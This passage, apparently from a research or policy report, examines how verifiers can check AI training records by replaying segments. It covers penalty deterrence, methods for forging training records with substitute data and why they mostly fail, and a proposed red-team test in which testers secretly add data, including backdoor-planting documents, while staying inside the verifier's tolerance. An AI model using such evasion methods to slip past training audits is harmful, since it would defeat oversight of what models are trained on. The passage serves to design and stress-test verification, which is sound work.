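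If the chance of detection is 1% and there are no false alarms, the penalty must be more than 99 times the gain from cheating to deter it. If the verifier also penalises 0.5% of honest provers, the penalty must be more than 198 times the gain. When false alarms are as common as detections, no penalty deters cheating, because honest provers run the same risk as dishonest ones. A verifier who relies on penalties therefore needs very few false alarms, which usually requires a wider tolerance or exact replay.

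For the fine-tuning job in *OVIG*, with 2,000 steps per interval, the provider would have to deposit about $256 if the committee checked 10% of the intervals and $2,436 if it checked 1%. Such sums are easy to collect in advance, but penalties for frontier developers might not be large enough to deter cheating. With a 1% chance of detection, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of global turnover would deter only cheating worth less than about 0.03% of turnover. Between states, it may be impossible to collect a penalty, and a government might value a secret military capability more than anything the other side could threaten to take away.

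### Whether a false dataset could give the same weights

A verifier might replay the right segment and still accept a false record if the prover has found permitted data that produces the same weights. Finding such data is easy for a network with one weight, but in a real model the false batch has to produce nearly the same change in every weight.

Researchers have found that a forger can sometimes use permitted data to come close to reproducing the real update. In one method, the forger assembles many candidate batches at random from the permitted data and declares the one whose update is nearest to the real one. Another method replaces each forbidden example with the most similar permitted example of the same class. The researchers who devised these methods argued that the remaining differences would look like hardware noise. If so, a company could train on someone's private photograph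 and present a record that lists a different image instead.

Suliman and colleagues tested that argument and found that the forgeries were usually far too inaccurate. For a network with 5.75 million weights trained on small colour images, the best forgeries missed the true weights by about $10^{-4}$ when one example in a batch of 1,000 was replaced, and by between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-1}$ when the whole batch was replaced. Honest repeats differed by at most $10^{-6}$. The only exception was a network with about 62,000 weights that recognised handwritten digits. Late in training, replacing one digit in 1,000 sometimes gave an error of $10^{-7}$, probably because many digits look almost the same. Even for this network, the results were unreliable, and forgery failed early in training.

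This is good evidence that the existing attacks fail, but it comes from single steps of small image classifiers. Over longer segments, the errors in honest training grow and the verifier needs a wider tolerance, which might make it accept some of the forgeries that failed these tests. The tests also don't rule out a better way to search for false batches.

Researchers also disagree about whether a verifier should accept any difference between the original training run and a repeat. According to Suliman and colleagues, earlier work by Baluta and colleagues argued that a repeat with the original seed, software and hardware should match exactly, so any difference is a sign of cheating. Baluta and colleagues also proved that existing methods can't forge an exact match. Suliman and colleagues agree that exact matching is possible under those conditions, but consider it unrealistic to require when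 the verifier doesn't have the original hardware. An exact match is a reasonable demand when the prover has to use deterministic software and the verifier has the same GPUs, but not when the verifier lacks that hardware.

An exact forgery may still exist. For simple networks, Suliman and colleagues reduce the search for one to solving a set of linear equations, which can have infinitely many solutions. But most of these solutions aren't valid images, because real pixels can take only 256 values and each image must have a single label. They conjecture that finding a valid solution may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression. Similar restrictions would apply to a language model, because text is made of tokens from a fixed set.

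Nobody has proved that forging a whole run is hard. Fang and colleagues show that this depends on whether knowing the final weights makes it easier to find a different series of training steps that leads to them, which is an unsolved problem. Choi and colleagues argue informally that if the seed has to come from the dataset, a forger would have to try an enormous number of seeds. The units in a layer with 1,000 hidden units can be reordered in 1,000! (1,000 × 999 × 998 × ... × 1) ways without changing what the network does, and training from a reordered start leads to equally reordered final weights. A random start is therefore unlikely to lead to the ordering the forger needs. The argument assumes that the differently ordered final weights are far apart, so it fails for simple linear models, where training ends at nearly the same weights from any start.

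Later work has focused on blocking the known forging methods. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for proving that a developer has removed someone's data from a model, defines forgery as a game that the forger wins by finding a batch without the deleted data whose gradient is close enough to that of a batch with it. The system defends against both the random search and replacing examples with similar ones. This makes its proofs harder to abuse, but a new forging method might need a new defence.

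For now, a prover with a small dataset has little reason to attempt any of this, because it would be much easier to train on the data in one segment and accept a 1% risk that the verifier replays that segment.

### Measuring the threshold at frontier scale

A developer could measure the noise threshold directly by lending a team of testers one of its largest training systems. The testers would take checkpoints from early, middle and late in a real run and replay honest segments of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. They would run each replay on the same GPUs, on a different model of GPU, and with the work divided among a different number of chips. The replays would show how large honest errors are and how often unusually large ones occur.

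A second team would then secretly add data to some of the segments, in amounts from 400,000 to 400 million tokens. The data should include ordinary web text, code and documents that plant a backdoor. This team should know the tolerance and try to stay within it, for example by spreading the data out or taking smaller training steps than it declares. The testers would compare both weights and gradients and report the smallest addition they caught 90% of the time, with a 1% chance of a false alarm over a whole audit. They should also check whether the additions they missed had changed the model's behaviour.

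Honest replays would be the most expensive part. If an audit checks ten segments and can have at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, only about 0.1% of honest segments can exceed the tolerance. To be 95% confident of that without assuming how the errors are distributed, the testers would need about 3,000 honest replays with none above the tolerance. At $1,000 a step, as in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' example of a $100 million run, this would cost $3 million if each segment is one step and $30 million if each is ten. Fitting a curve to a few hundred replays would cost less but might miss the rare large errors that determine the tolerance.

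The testers should repeat the experiment with deterministic software on matching GPUs. If every honest replay matched exactly, apart from identifiable hardware faults, the noise threshold would fall to a single document, and the verifier could use its whole budget to replay more of the run. If some replays still failed without explanation, their rate would show how many altered steps a prover could pass off as faults.
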